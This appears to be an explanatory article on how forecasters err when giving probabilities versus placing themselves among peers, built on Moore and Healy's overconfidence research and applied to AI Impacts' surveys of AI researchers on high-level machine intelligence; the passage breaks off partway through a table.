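# Asking forecasters where they stand among their peers, and asking them for probabilities: how each errs, and what this means for surveys of AI researchers

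## What is the difference between giving a probability and saying where one stands among peers?

Expert surveys help us learn about events that are too far off, or too unlike the past, to predict from records. The surveyor asks people who know a field what they expect and reports the spread of their answers. The research group AI Impacts has run a series of such surveys of AI researchers since 2016. The surveys' main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fourth round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

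The year 2042 summarises absolute estimates, which are answers on the scale of the thing being estimated, such as a probability, a year or a number of correct answers. A surveyor can also ask about relative standing, or where a respondent stands among her peers. The respondent might say that she is above average, name a percentile, or say that she expects HLMI sooner than most. People make different mistakes with the two kinds of answer, and in experiments the mistakes on hard tasks go in the opposite direction from those on easy ones.

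### Five questions for one researcher

Marta, an invented AI researcher, fills in a questionnaire in December 2024 alongside the real respondents to the fourth round. She thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will exist by 2045. The questionnaire has ten forecasting questions with deadlines up to 2040, including one about HLMI, and five questions that matter here.

| Question | Marta's answer | Kind of answer | What settles it | When |
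|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is HLMI by the end of 2040? | 40% | Absolute estimate | Whether HLMI exists by then | End of 2040 at the latest |
| How many of your ten forecasts will prove right? | 7 | Absolute estimate, of her own performance | The count of right forecasts | When the last deadline passes |
| What percentage of your colleagues will you beat for accuracy? | 60% | Skill placement | Her score and everyone else's on the same ten questions | After the last deadline, if someone scores them all |
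| Is your 50% date for HLMI earlier or later than the typical colleague's? | Earlier | Opinion placement | The colleagues' dates | When the answers are in |
| What 50% date will the median colleague give? | 2050 | Peer prediction | The median of those dates | When the answers are in |

Researchers could also reverse the first question by giving a probability and asking for a date. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked others how many years would pass before its probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both answers are absolute estimates. Checking either would also take judgment, because the definition of HLMI excludes work where being human is itself an advantage (AI Impacts gives jury service as the example) and concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone has adopted them. Two reasonable people might therefore still disagree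 in January 2041 about whether HLMI had arrived.

To answer the second question, Marta needs a rule for marking a probability forecast right or wrong. The simplest rule is to count it as right if the outcome she thought more likely happens. She gives HLMI by 2040 a 40% chance, so she thinks it more likely that HLMI won't arrive by then, and her forecast is right if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2040.

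The last two questions are about Marta's colleagues, not machines. If we take the survey's 2042 as the typical colleague's date, Marta's 2045 is later, so her answer to the fourth question is wrong and her peer prediction misses by eight years. Both answers were wrong once the last respondent replied, whatever happens by 2040. But that depends on who counts as a colleague. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, that about 10% replied, and that 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented. If Marta works at one of those companies and was thinking of her coworkers there, she could be right about them even though she is wrong about the survey's respondents.

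### Checking a probability

If HLMI arrives in 2038, that won't make Marta's 40% wrong, since she allowed for it. A single outcome can refute a probability only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%. Checking a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many events. If Marta is well calibrated, about 40% of the events to which she gives 40% will happen. In a geopolitical tournament, thousands of forecasters predicted the outcomes of hundreds of events over three years, and *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. The arrival of HLMI would be a single event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts calibration among the difficulties of surveying experts because they have no track record on predicting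 artificial general intelligence in particular.

Calibration is also too weak a standard by itself. Suppose five of ten events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50% chance and is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts give no information about which five will happen. A second gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful.

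The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$b = (f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over her forecasts. The first forecaster misses by 0.5 each time and scores 0.25, the figure that University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives for anyone who always says 50%. The second misses by 0.2 on eight events, scoring 0.04 on each, and by 0.8 on two, scoring 0.64 on each. Her total is 1.60 and her average is 0.16. Marta's 40% forecast on HLMI will score 0.36 if it arrives by 2040 and 0.16 if it does not.

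Such numbers mean little alone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, lead a forecasting leaderboard with a score of 0.086, while the best language-model entries score 0.103. It acknowledges that a reader cannot tell from this whether 0.086 is very good or whether the gap is large. This is partly because scores depend on the questions, and a batch of near-certainties gives everybody a low score. A ranking avoids that problem because everyone in it faced the same batch. This is an attraction of the third question, and it explains why someone might want to know Marta's percentile as well as her score.

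### Three ways of being overconfident

People use the word "overconfidence" for several mistakes, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), pulled apart.

Overestimation is believing that one's performance is better than it is. If Marta expects seven of her ten forecasts to be right and five are, she has overestimated by two.

Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher among others than one does; the opposite error is underplacement. Thinking oneself better than others is no error for someone who is better, so Moore and Healy subtract the true difference from the believed one:

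$$\text{overplacement} = (E[X_i] - E[X_j]) - (x_i - x_j)$$

Here $E[X_i]$ is the score a person expects for herself and $E[X_j]$ the score she expects for someone else, while $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their actual scores. Suppose Marta also expects a randomly chosen colleague to get seven forecasts right, and that the colleague, like her, gets five. Her overplacement is $(7-7)-(5-5)=0$, so she overestimated her score but placed herself correctly. Had she expected eight from the colleague, the result would be $-1$, and she would have overestimated her score and underplaced herself on the same ten questions. Both errors can occur together because she thought AI was more predictable than it is and overestimated her colleague's score by more than her own.

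Overprecision is being surer of one's answer than its accuracy warrants. People can be overprecise whether their estimates are too high or too low. Psychologists usually test for it by asking people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value. In earlier studies cited by Moore and Healy, such ranges contained it less than half the time. Marta is overprecise if she is 90% sure of getting between six and eight forecasts right, but the ranges she gives with that much confidence contain the true value well under 90% of the time. People can also be overprecise about their rank. The procedure in *Overconfidence is universal?* has people assign probabilities to the possible placements, so it can show that two people who both name the 60th percentile differ in how sure they are of it.

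It matters for surveys that a probability on a single question cannot tell overestimation from overprecision. In a classic quiz format, people say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and then state, between 50% and 100%, how sure they are of having answered correctly. Someone who says 95% too often is overestimating her performance and overrating the precision of her knowledge in one and the same act. She cannot be too sure of having got the item wrong either, since with two options that would amount to being sure of the other one. A count over a set of questions does better. Marta can be much too sure that she will get only three right, and then she is underestimating and overprecise together. That is why the second question on her questionnaire is worth asking even though her ten probabilities already imply an answer to it. (If she is on average 70% sure of the side she favours,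 she should expect seven right.)

These distinctions are newer than much of the research. Moore and Healy searched a database of psychology papers for "overconfidence" and found that roughly 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. The last figure understates the interest in ranking, because another 146 articles turned up under "better-than-average". They complained that researchers routinely assumed all three had the same psychological cause, and so applied findings about one to another.

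### Accuracy and opinion are different rankings

The third and fourth questions on Marta's questionnaire both compare her with colleagues, but in different ways. Skill placement ranks her on accuracy, while opinion placement locates her forecast among other forecasts. A researcher whose date is thirty years earlier than everyone else's has an extreme forecast, but she may turn out to be the best forecaster in the field or the worst. Another who gives exactly the median date may beat nearly everyone if the median is about right. We can't infer Marta's place in one ranking from her place in the other until the outcomes are known.

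Most experiments concern skill placement, in which participants take a trivia quiz, or think about how well they drive or juggle, and say how they compare with others. Many other studies ask people whether they are more likely than others to have a heart attack or lose their job. These questions seem closer to forecasting, but each person is predicting an event in her own life, whereas AI researchers are all predicting the same event, the arrival of HLMI, and differ only in what they believe about it. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. This was a question about opinion placement, so applying a result about quiz scores to it requires further argument.

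The phrase "relative judgement" can also cause confusion. When Welsh and Begg (2018) write in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* that people are better at relative than at absolute judgements, they mean comparing possible values of an unknown quantity, not comparing oneself with peers. Their computer tool shows a person two values, say 100 and 200, and the person picks the one they think is closer to the truth and states how confident they are. Picking 100 with complete confidence rules out everything above 150, the midpoint; picking 200 with 70% confidence counts as a best guess of 170. The tool uses ten such choices to produce a range and an averaged guess. When 31 students estimated the number of circles on a screen, about 85% of the tool's ranges contained the true number, against less than 30% for three methods in which the students named the limits themselves. A good part of that gain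 came from the width of the tool's ranges, which averaged 264 circles against 72 to 84 for the other methods, but the tool's guesses also tracked the true numbers much better. Marta could use the tool to say whether HLMI will arrive closer to 2035 or 2055, without comparing herself with her colleagues.

### Asking for a comparison, or working one out

A surveyor can find out how Marta sees herself among her colleagues in two ways, which Chambers and Windschitl (2004), in *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, call the direct and indirect methods. In the direct method, Marta makes the comparison herself, as in the third and fourth questions. In the indirect method, she gives one absolute estimate for herself and another for her peers, and the surveyor subtracts one from the other. She expects seven right answers from herself and seven from a colleague, so by the indirect method she thinks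 she is no better than others, although she put herself ahead of 60% of them when asked directly. Her own estimate of 2045 is five years earlier than the median of 2050 she predicts for her peers, which agrees with her direct answer.

The methods do not reliably give the same result with real people either. In their meta-analysis *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2020) found that people tend more strongly to rate themselves above average under the direct method. The answer scale may be one reason. In *When good = better than average*, Moore (2007) gave 139 students a trivia quiz, then asked each for their own score, an opponent's score, a rating from 1 ("well below average") to 7 ("well above average"), and the percentage of the group that had scored below them. The rating and the percentage are both direct comparisons, but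 only the percentage has a correct answer, because the rating scale doesn't define whether someone who beat two thirds of the group is a 5 or a 6.

The word "average" is ambiguous. If nine forecasters get six questions right and the tenth gets none, the mean is 5.4 and nine out of ten are above it, but a majority can't be above the median. People may have neither in mind when they read "average". Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because “Average” Is Often Construed as Below-Median*, had participants compare themselves with an average person, a typical person, and people at the 40th, 50th and 60th percentiles. What participants took "average" to mean shifted with how difficult they thought the ability was. Asking for a percentile is safer, though some respondents struggle with the idea. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* explained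 percentiles with examples and still added a version in which people chose which quarter of the group they were in.

Percentiles also let a surveyor detect overplacement as soon as the survey closes, which is useful when the outcomes are decades away. Chambers and Windschitl point out that researchers rarely measure participants' true standing, so they cannot say whether any one person who claims to be above average is mistaken. They can still judge the group, because accurate percentiles should average about 50. If all the respondents to an AI survey rank their accuracy against one another and their percentiles average 65, the group has overplaced itself. The surveyor won't know which respondents misjudged themselves until the forecasts come due.

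## How do the two kinds of answer err on easy and on hard questions?

After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own scores but think other people did better than them. After an easy quiz, they tend to underestimate their own scores but think other people did worse. Earlier studies had mostly found these errors separately, with people overestimating their scores on difficult trivia and overplacing themselves (ranking themselves too high) on everyday skills such as driving. Moore and Healy found the whole pattern in one experiment by having the same people take easy and hard quizzes and estimate both their own scores and someone else's.

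### Eighteen quizzes

The experimenters recruited 82 people (average age 24) at Carnegie Mellon University by advertising a study called "Tons o' Trivia". Each participant took 18 ten-question quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard one on each of six topics. One easy question asked for the capital of the United States, and one hard question asked which album had outsold Michael Jackson's *Thriller* (the answer was a collection of the Eagles' greatest hits). The quizzes came in random order, except that each block of three included one at each level, so participants had little idea how hard the next quiz would be.

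In each round, a participant first predicted her own score and that of a randomly chosen person who had taken the quiz earlier. She then took the quiz and estimated both scores again before seeing the answers. After marking her own quiz, she estimated the other person's score one last time and then learned what it was. For each estimate, she divided 100% among the eleven possible scores, and Moore and Healy took the mean of that distribution as her estimated score.

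Participants had reasons to try hard and to answer honestly. A round paid $25 multiplied by the participant's percentile rank on the quiz, so beating half the others earned $12.50. Each estimate paid up to $2 more, under the rule

$$\text{payment} = 1 + 2p - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability she gave to a score of $k$ and $p$ is the probability she gave to the score that occurred. This is $2 minus a Brier score summed over the eleven possible scores. Complete certainty earned $2 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong, while an even spread earned about $1.09 whatever happened. Anyone trying to maximise her expected earnings did best by reporting what she believed, so boasting or false modesty would have cost her money. The experimenters paid each person the average of five randomly chosen rounds, which came to about $20 for an hour and a half.

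The table shows the estimates participants made after taking each quiz but before seeing the answers. The estimates of the other person's score are from Moore and Healy's *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a paper on the same experiment.

| Average, out of 10 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Estimated own score | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Estimated score of the other person | 8.26 | 6.15 | 2.95 |
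| Overestimation (own estimate minus actual score) | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Expected lead over the other person | +0.38 | −0.22 | −1.45 |
| Overplacement (expected lead minus true lead) | +0.48 | +0.04 | −1.36 |

The last two rows differ because the participants scored lower than the people they were compared with, by about 0.1 of a point on easy and hard quizzes and 0.3 on medium ones. On hard quizzes they expected to score 1.45 points lower, so they underplaced themselves by 1.36 points.

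Participants could tell easy quizzes from hard ones, but their score estimates differed too little between the two. Actual scores were 8.2 points higher on easy quizzes than on hard ones, while participants' estimates were 7.1 points higher for themselves and only 5.3 points higher for the other person. The shortfall in estimates of their own scores produces the errors in estimation, and the larger shortfall in estimates of the other person's score produces the errors in placement. Moore and Healy attribute both shortfalls to people knowing imperfectly how they did and even less about how others did.

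Healy and Moore show in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a longer working paper with the same title, that these averages reflect common errors rather than a few people's huge mistakes. After 63% of hard quizzes, the participant thought she had lost to the other person by more than half a point, but she was right in only 40% of those cases. When she was wrong, the two had usually tied, since the most common score on a hard quiz was zero. After 45% of easy quizzes, the participant thought she had won by more than half a point, and she was right in 36% of those cases.

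The medium quizzes are less informative because, when a task is neither easy nor hard, the choice of comparison can change whether people expect to lead or trail. The main group compared themselves with a randomly chosen participant and expected to trail by 0.22. In a pilot study with the same quizzes, Healy and Moore had people compare themselves with the median participant instead, and these people expected to lead by 0.26.

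Feedback made little difference. Participants learned both scores at the end of every round, yet they underplaced themselves by 1.46 points on the hard quiz in the first block and by 1.39 points in the last block. Overestimation on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 to 0.63, but Moore and Healy found no statistically reliable trend.

The two errors move in opposite directions as tasks get harder, so across the 18 quizzes the correlation between average overestimation and average overplacement was −0.64. Among people taking the same quiz, however, the correlation was +0.29, because someone who overestimates her own score will tend to overplace herself too. A group's underplacement is therefore some evidence that it found the task hard, but a surveyor shouldn't assume that the members who underplaced themselves the most also overestimated their scores the most.

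### Jugglers, programmers and the vegetation of the Amazon

The psychologist Justin Kruger had already shown in 1999 that people often rate themselves below average. He asked participants to give their percentile among their peers for eight abilities. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, reprint his results:

| Ability | Average percentile people gave themselves |
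|---|---|
| Driving | 65.4 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 |
| Using a computer mouse | 58.8 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 |
| Juggling | 26.5 |
| Programming | 24.8 |

All of these averages except the one for telling jokes differ reliably from 50. However, Kruger's measure of difficulty is a problem, because he classed an activity as difficult if a separate group of 39 people had rated their own skill at it as low. It is less surprising that people who think they are bad at something also think they are worse at it than others.

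Korbmacher and colleagues dealt with this by varying the difficulty themselves. They randomly assigned 756 online workers to rate themselves on Kruger's original abilities, on easier versions or on harder ones. For example, the easier versions included juggling two balls and driving an automatic car at home, while the harder ones included juggling four balls and driving a manual car in a country where people drive on the opposite side of the road. People tended to rate themselves above average on the easier versions and below average on the harder ones. Kruger's original results also replicated.

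People show the same pessimism about contests. Moore and Healy cite a study by Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003) in which participants on average gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. One of the two has to win (ignoring ties), so accurate estimates would average 50%.

In *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, Moore and Small (2007) tested whether what people know about themselves and others could explain why they overplace themselves on easy tasks and underplace themselves on hard ones. All three experiments showed this reversal, along with overestimation on hard tasks. In one, accurate information about their own performance made participants even more likely to think they were above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones, while accurate information about other people's performance had the opposite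 effect. In another, participants compared two other people, about whom they knew different amounts, and the main findings held. Vanity can't explain that result, because participants weren't judging themselves, and it doesn't readily explain why people underplace themselves on hard tasks. For a survey, the results also suggest that showing respondents their peers' past scores should reduce errors in placement, while showing them only their own scores could make those errors worse.

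### Stated probabilities

Psychologists knew how difficulty affects absolute estimates long before they knew how it affects placement. They found that people's confidence exceeds their accuracy on hard questions and falls short of it on easy ones, and called this the hard-easy effect. Healy and Moore trace the finding to work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1977, and quote Griffin and Tversky, who later called it "one of the most consistent findings in the calibration literature".

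Suppose someone answers 20 hard questions with two options each. She is 70% sure of her answers on average but gets only 12 right, or 60%. On 20 easy questions, she is 80% sure on average and gets 18 right, or 90%. Her confidence rose by ten points, so she noticed that the second set was easier, but her accuracy rose by thirty. She is overconfident by ten points on the hard set and underconfident by ten on the easy one.

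About three quarters of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy reviewed had measured confidence one question at a time, which mixes overestimation with overprecision. Their own experiment avoided this by using quiz totals and still found the effect, though it was modest. An overestimate of 0.79 on a ten-question quiz is about eight percentage points per question, and the underestimate on easy quizzes is about two. Some critics think part of the effect comes from how researchers choose questions and measure errors.

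The effect doesn't tell us whether to raise or lower a forecast about AI. Marta gives HLMI by 2040 a 40% chance, so she is 60% confident that it won't arrive by then. If questions like this are hard, we should expect people who say 60% to be right less than 60% of the time. This is a reason to move her forecast toward 50%, which would slightly raise the chance she gives HLMI. A colleague who gave it a 70% chance would have to lower that forecast for the same reason.

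### Too sure at every level

Participants were overprecise on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike, whether they were estimating their own scores or somebody else's. For each estimate, Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which the participant had given a total probability closest to 90%. Participants gave these ranges an average probability of 90.5%, but the ranges contained the true score only 73.1% of the time.

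How much participants knew mattered more. Their ranges contained the true score 55% of the time before a quiz and 86% of the time afterwards. The ranges missed partly because participants didn't expect extreme results. Healy and Moore report that half of all scores were either zero or ten, but before taking a quiz people gave those two outcomes a combined chance of only 16%. In the final round, after seeing 17 sets of results, they still gave them only 25%. This is worrying for anyone who asks for forecasts on unfamiliar questions, since a forecaster is usually more like someone who hasn't yet taken the quiz.

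Moore and Healy argue that overprecision makes the other two errors smaller. A participant who isn't sure how she did will hedge toward the score she expected beforehand, which is too high if the quiz was hard and too low if it was easy. If she trusts her impression of how it went, even more than she should, she hedges less and ends up closer to her actual score. Consistent with this, people who gave wider ranges made larger errors. The width of the range correlated with overestimation on hard quizzes at 0.47 and with underestimation on easy quizzes at 0.45. Wider ranges also went with larger errors in placement, but the correlations were lower (0.27 on hard quizzes and 0.38 on easy ones).

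This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants who gave narrower ranges also made more accurate estimates. The correlations therefore can't separate justified confidence from overprecision. Healy and Moore got a different result for overprecision before the quiz. The people who had been most overprecise in predicting their own scores overplaced themselves slightly less after easy quizzes, but underplaced themselves slightly more after hard ones. Being too sure of one's impression of a quiz may therefore reduce the other errors, but this needn't hold for overprecise predictions made beforehand.

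### Does the same person make the same mistake twice?

If overestimation were a stable trait, a surveyor could give AI researchers a trivia quiz, measure how much each overestimated her score, and adjust her forecasts accordingly. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore tested whether such errors carry over from one task to another. They asked baseball fans to predict the winners of ten upcoming games, solve ten visual puzzles and guess the weights of ten people from photographs. After each task, the fans estimated how many they had got right and what the average participant would score.

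A person's error on one task was only weakly correlated with her error on another. Among 381 participants, the average correlation between tasks was 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. When 138 of them repeated the exercise ten months later, with a fourth task added, the averages were 0.15 and 0.19. Even at 0.19, one error accounts for less than 4% of the variation in another.

Some of this instability is probably noise. Predicting ten baseball games involves a great deal of luck, and the fans' actual scores on the two occasions were almost unrelated. Their estimates of their own scores were steadier, with a correlation of 0.35 across the ten months. The error is the difference between a fairly stable estimate and a lucky or unlucky score, so it looks erratic. But the surveyor's plan still doesn't work, because she needs to know the error itself to correct a forecast.

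Overprecision looked much more stable, with average correlations between tasks of 0.68 and 0.65. But the researchers measured it by asking people to assign percentages to the scores other participants might have got, then comparing the spread of those guesses with the real spread. The real spread was the same for everybody, so the correlation only shows that the same people gave wide or narrow distributions each time. On average the distributions were too wide, the opposite of what Moore and Healy had found. Li and colleagues conclude that overprecision might be a stable trait, depending on how one asks about it. When they asked for certainty in several ways, including a rating, a bet and a 90% range, the answers agreed less than they should have if all the methods measured the same thing.

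### From quizzes to forecasts

Someone who has just taken a quiz has a sense of how it went, because she knows which answers she was sure of and which she made up. A forecaster might know that a question felt difficult, but she has no similar sense of whether her answer was right until the outcome is known.

The predictions that Moore and Healy collected before each quiz show how much experience of the task matters. Participants about to take a hard quiz expected to score 5.63 and expected the other person to score 5.58. They went on to score 0.71, so they had overestimated their scores by almost five points, but they hadn't underplaced themselves. After taking the quiz, they overestimated by only 0.79 points but did underplace themselves.

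The baseball study covers a case between these two, in which people have answered the questions but may have little idea how they did. The fans estimated how many of their ten predictions would prove correct, which is the second question on Marta's questionnaire. The table gives their average answers.

| Task | Actual score | Estimated own score | Estimated average of others | Overestimation | Overplacement |
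|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball forecasts | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Visual puzzles | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Weight guesses | 1.9 | 5.4 | 5.3 | +3.6 | +0.1 |

Guessing weights was by far the hardest task, since a guess had to be within ten pounds to count. There was no underplacement on it, although underplacement should have been greatest here if it depended only on how badly a group performs. This is probably because the task didn't feel hard. People can easily think of a plausible weight when they look at a photograph, whereas they notice when they can't name an album.

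Participants made the opposite error on the fourth task, which the researchers added ten months later. They saw ten blurred pictures for a quarter of a second each and chose between two descriptions of each one, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. On average they got 5.6 right but thought they had got 2.4, fewer than the 5 they could expect from guessing, and they thought others had got 3.9. They both underestimated and underplaced themselves, a combination that didn't occur at any level of difficulty in Moore and Healy's averages. People seem to place themselves according to how hard a task feels, and to overestimate themselves when it is harder than it feels. This is an interpretation of the averages, which the study wasn't designed to test.

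People seem to err differently on sports forecasts than on hard quizzes. The baseball fans did no better than chance, but they slightly overestimated their scores and placed themselves about right. In a related study, 135 American football fans predicted ten games in each of two consecutive weeks. They expected to get 6.5 right in the first week and 5.8 in the second, and expected the average participant to get 6.0 and 5.5. They actually got 5.7 and 5.0, so they overplaced themselves even though they did little better than chance. The researchers had screened out anyone who couldn't answer questions about the previous season's championship, so the participants were comparing themselves with other fans.

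Moore and Healy think their findings also apply to predictions about the future, and point to research on health risks. Women greatly overestimate their chance of getting breast cancer but think they are less at risk than other women, and smokers do the same with lung cancer. Most people avoid these diseases, so avoiding them counts as an easy task, and people make the same errors as on easy quizzes. They are too pessimistic about themselves and even more pessimistic about everybody else. But a smoker knows more about her own smoking than about other people's. Marta has no such private knowledge about when HLMI will arrive, although she may know more about her own forecasting record than about her colleagues'.

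If AI researchers said they were worse than their peers at forecasting HLMI, that would suggest the question feels hard to them. If they rated themselves average, we couldn't conclude that the question is easy, since the people guessing weights also rated themselves average while getting four out of five wrong.

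## Why would the errors reverse when difficulty is uncertain?

When someone seems to have done badly on a quiz, the quiz may have been hard, she may be bad at it, or she may have done better than she thinks. Moore and Healy explain the reversal by supposing that people can't tell which of these is true, so they give some weight to each. On a hard quiz, the average person scores low only because the quiz is hard. If she thinks she partly misjudged her answers, she'll overestimate her score. If she partly blames her own lack of skill, she'll think other people did better. On an easy quiz, the same reasoning leads her to underestimate her score and to think she did better than other people.

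### From one impression to two estimates

Suppose Marta takes a ten-question trivia quiz. Moore and Healy write her score as

$$X = S + L$$

where $S$ is the quiz's ease, meaning the average score of everyone who takes it, and $L$ is how far Marta's own score departs from that average through skill or luck. Before the quiz she expects $S$ to be $m$, with variance $v_S$. (Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, so a large $v_S$ means she has little idea how hard the quiz will be.) She expects $L$ to be zero, with variance $v_L$, so she starts out thinking she is no better or worse than others.

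Afterwards she has an impression of how the quiz went:

$$Y = X + E$$

Here $E$ is the error in her impression, with mean zero and variance $v_E$. The unknowns $S$, $L$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed.

Marta's impression differs from what she expected by $Y - m$. This surprise is the sum of three things she can't observe separately: how far the quiz's ease departs from $m$, her own deviation, and her error. Under Bayes's rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, she should divide the surprise among them in proportion to their variances, because a quantity that varies more is likely to have contributed more. If $T = v_S + v_L + v_E$, she attributes a share $v_S/T$ to the quiz, $v_L/T$ to herself and $v_E/T$ to error in her impression.

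Her own score consists of $S$ and $L$, so her estimate of it includes the first two shares:

$$E[X \mid Y] = m + \frac{v_S + v_L}{T}(Y - m)$$

Another person's score is $S$ plus that person's own deviation, about which Marta has learned nothing. Her estimate of it includes only the quiz's share:

$$E[X_{\text{other}} \mid Y] = m + \frac{v_S}{T}(Y - m)$$

Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives the lead she expects over the other person:

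$$\text{expected lead} = \frac{v_L}{T}(Y - m)$$

The first formula above differs from the one Moore and Healy print. For a person's own score, they give $m$ a weight of $(v_L + v_E)/T$, which is the right weight for other people's scores. The weight for her own score should be $v_E/T$. The printed weight looks like a misprint, because they also write that someone who sees her score without error will estimate it correctly, which that weight doesn't allow. The first formula agrees with the standard result for normal distributions, which Vaeth (2025) gives in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*.

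### A hard quiz and an easy one

Suppose Marta expects an average score of 5, with $v_S = 4$ and $v_L = v_E = 2$, so $T = 8$. The true average is 2 on a hard quiz and 8 on an easy one. The table shows the case of the average person, whose own deviation and error are both zero.

| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score, and impression of it | 2 | 8 |
| Surprise | −3 | +3 |
| Expected own score | 5 − (6/8) × 3 = 2.75 | 5 + (6/8) × 3 = 7.25 |
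| Expected score of another person | 5 − (4/8) × 3 = 3.5 | 5 + (4/8) × 3 = 6.5 |
| Overestimation | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Overplacement | −0.75 | +0.75 |

On the hard quiz, she has to explain a shortfall of three points. She attributes 1.5 points to the quiz, 0.75 to her own weakness and 0.75 to a misleading impression, although the quiz caused the whole shortfall. The 0.75 she attributes to a misleading impression is her overestimation, and the 0.75 she attributes to her own weakness is her underplacement.

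She would find it hard to correct these errors, since she has already allowed for the quiz being harder than she expected. If she always blamed the quiz for the whole shortfall, she would misjudge her standing whenever she really had done worse than others.

These errors are averages, and individuals vary around them. Someone who is a point better than average scores 3 on the hard quiz. If her impression is accurate, she expects 3.5 for herself and 4 for another person, so she thinks she is half a point behind when she is actually a point ahead. With these numbers, only about 7% of those who take the hard quiz have an impression above 5 and therefore think they have beaten the average.

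In Moore and Healy's experiment, taking a quiz changed people's estimates in roughly this way. Estimates of their own scores moved by an average of 3.43 points, and estimates of the other person's score moved by 2.63. In a regression, which separates the influence of several factors, each additional point in a participant's actual score went with an increase of 0.86 points in her estimate of her own score and 0.31 in her estimate of the other person's. What she had expected before the quiz had little influence on her estimate of her own score (0.08 per point) and more on her estimate of the other person's (0.28).

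The model fits two details less well. Even among participants with the same score, estimates of the other person's score rose by 0.35 points for each extra point in the quiz's average. In the model, Marta learns about difficulty only through her impression of her own score, but real participants could also judge from the questions how hard others would find them. The model also implies that estimates should be accurate when a quiz is as hard as people expected. Participants had expected to score 5.36 on average, but their estimates were most accurate on quizzes with an average near 7. Moore and Healy think this is because people know better how they did on easy questions. The figures support this explanation, since participants' estimates moved about 94% of the way from their expected score to their actual score after easy quizzes, compared with 84% after hard ones. A better version of the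 model would make $v_E$ larger on hard quizzes.

### How much people know about the difficulty

If the experimenter announces that the average score on the hard quiz is 2, Marta has $m = 2$ and $v_S = 0$. The average person's score then doesn't surprise her, so she expects 2 for herself and for anyone else, and both average errors vanish. Individuals will still misjudge themselves, but their errors cancel across the group.

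A hint has a smaller effect. Suppose Marta hears that quizzes of this kind average about 3, and her uncertainty about this one falls to $v_S = 1$. With that hint, the average person expects 2.4 for herself and 2.8 for another, so each error shrinks from 0.75 to 0.4. But a false hint can make the errors larger. If she is certain that the average is 5, she can't attribute any of her low score to a hard quiz, and she expects 3.5 for herself and 5 for another person. Both errors are then 1.5, twice what they were without a hint.

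Someone who knows very little about a quiz's difficulty will readily blame the quiz for a bad result, and so will expect others to have done badly too. In the extreme case, which Moore and Healy make explicit, a person who attributes her whole surprise to the task won't misplace herself, since the task was the same for everybody. The formulas therefore don't imply that people misplace themselves most when they know least about the difficulty.

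On the other hand, people who know less about the difficulty also meet bigger surprises. The typical size of a surprise about difficulty is its standard deviation, $\sqrt{v_S}$, and for a surprise of that size

$$\text{misplacement} = \frac{v_L\sqrt{v_S}}{v_S + v_L + v_E}$$

This is largest when $v_S = v_L + v_E$, or when Marta is as uncertain about the quiz as about her own deviation and error put together. With $v_L = v_E = 2$, the peak is at 4:

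| Uncertainty about difficulty ($v_S$) | Typical surprise | Share put down to the quiz | Misplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.4 |

The peak follows from the model, but Moore and Healy's experiment did not test for it, since it did not vary how much people knew about difficulty in advance. If the peak is real, a group that places itself correctly may know how hard its task is or may have almost no idea. That would make it difficult to infer from AI researchers' self-placement how hard their questions are.

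### How much people know about their own performance

The model also applies when people have only a vague impression of how they did. The next table shows its results for the same hard quiz, with $m = 5$, $v_S = 4$ and $v_L = 2$, as that impression gets steadily noisier.

| Noise in the impression ($v_E$) | Expected own score | Expected score of another | Overestimation | Underplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
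| 0 (she knows her score) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
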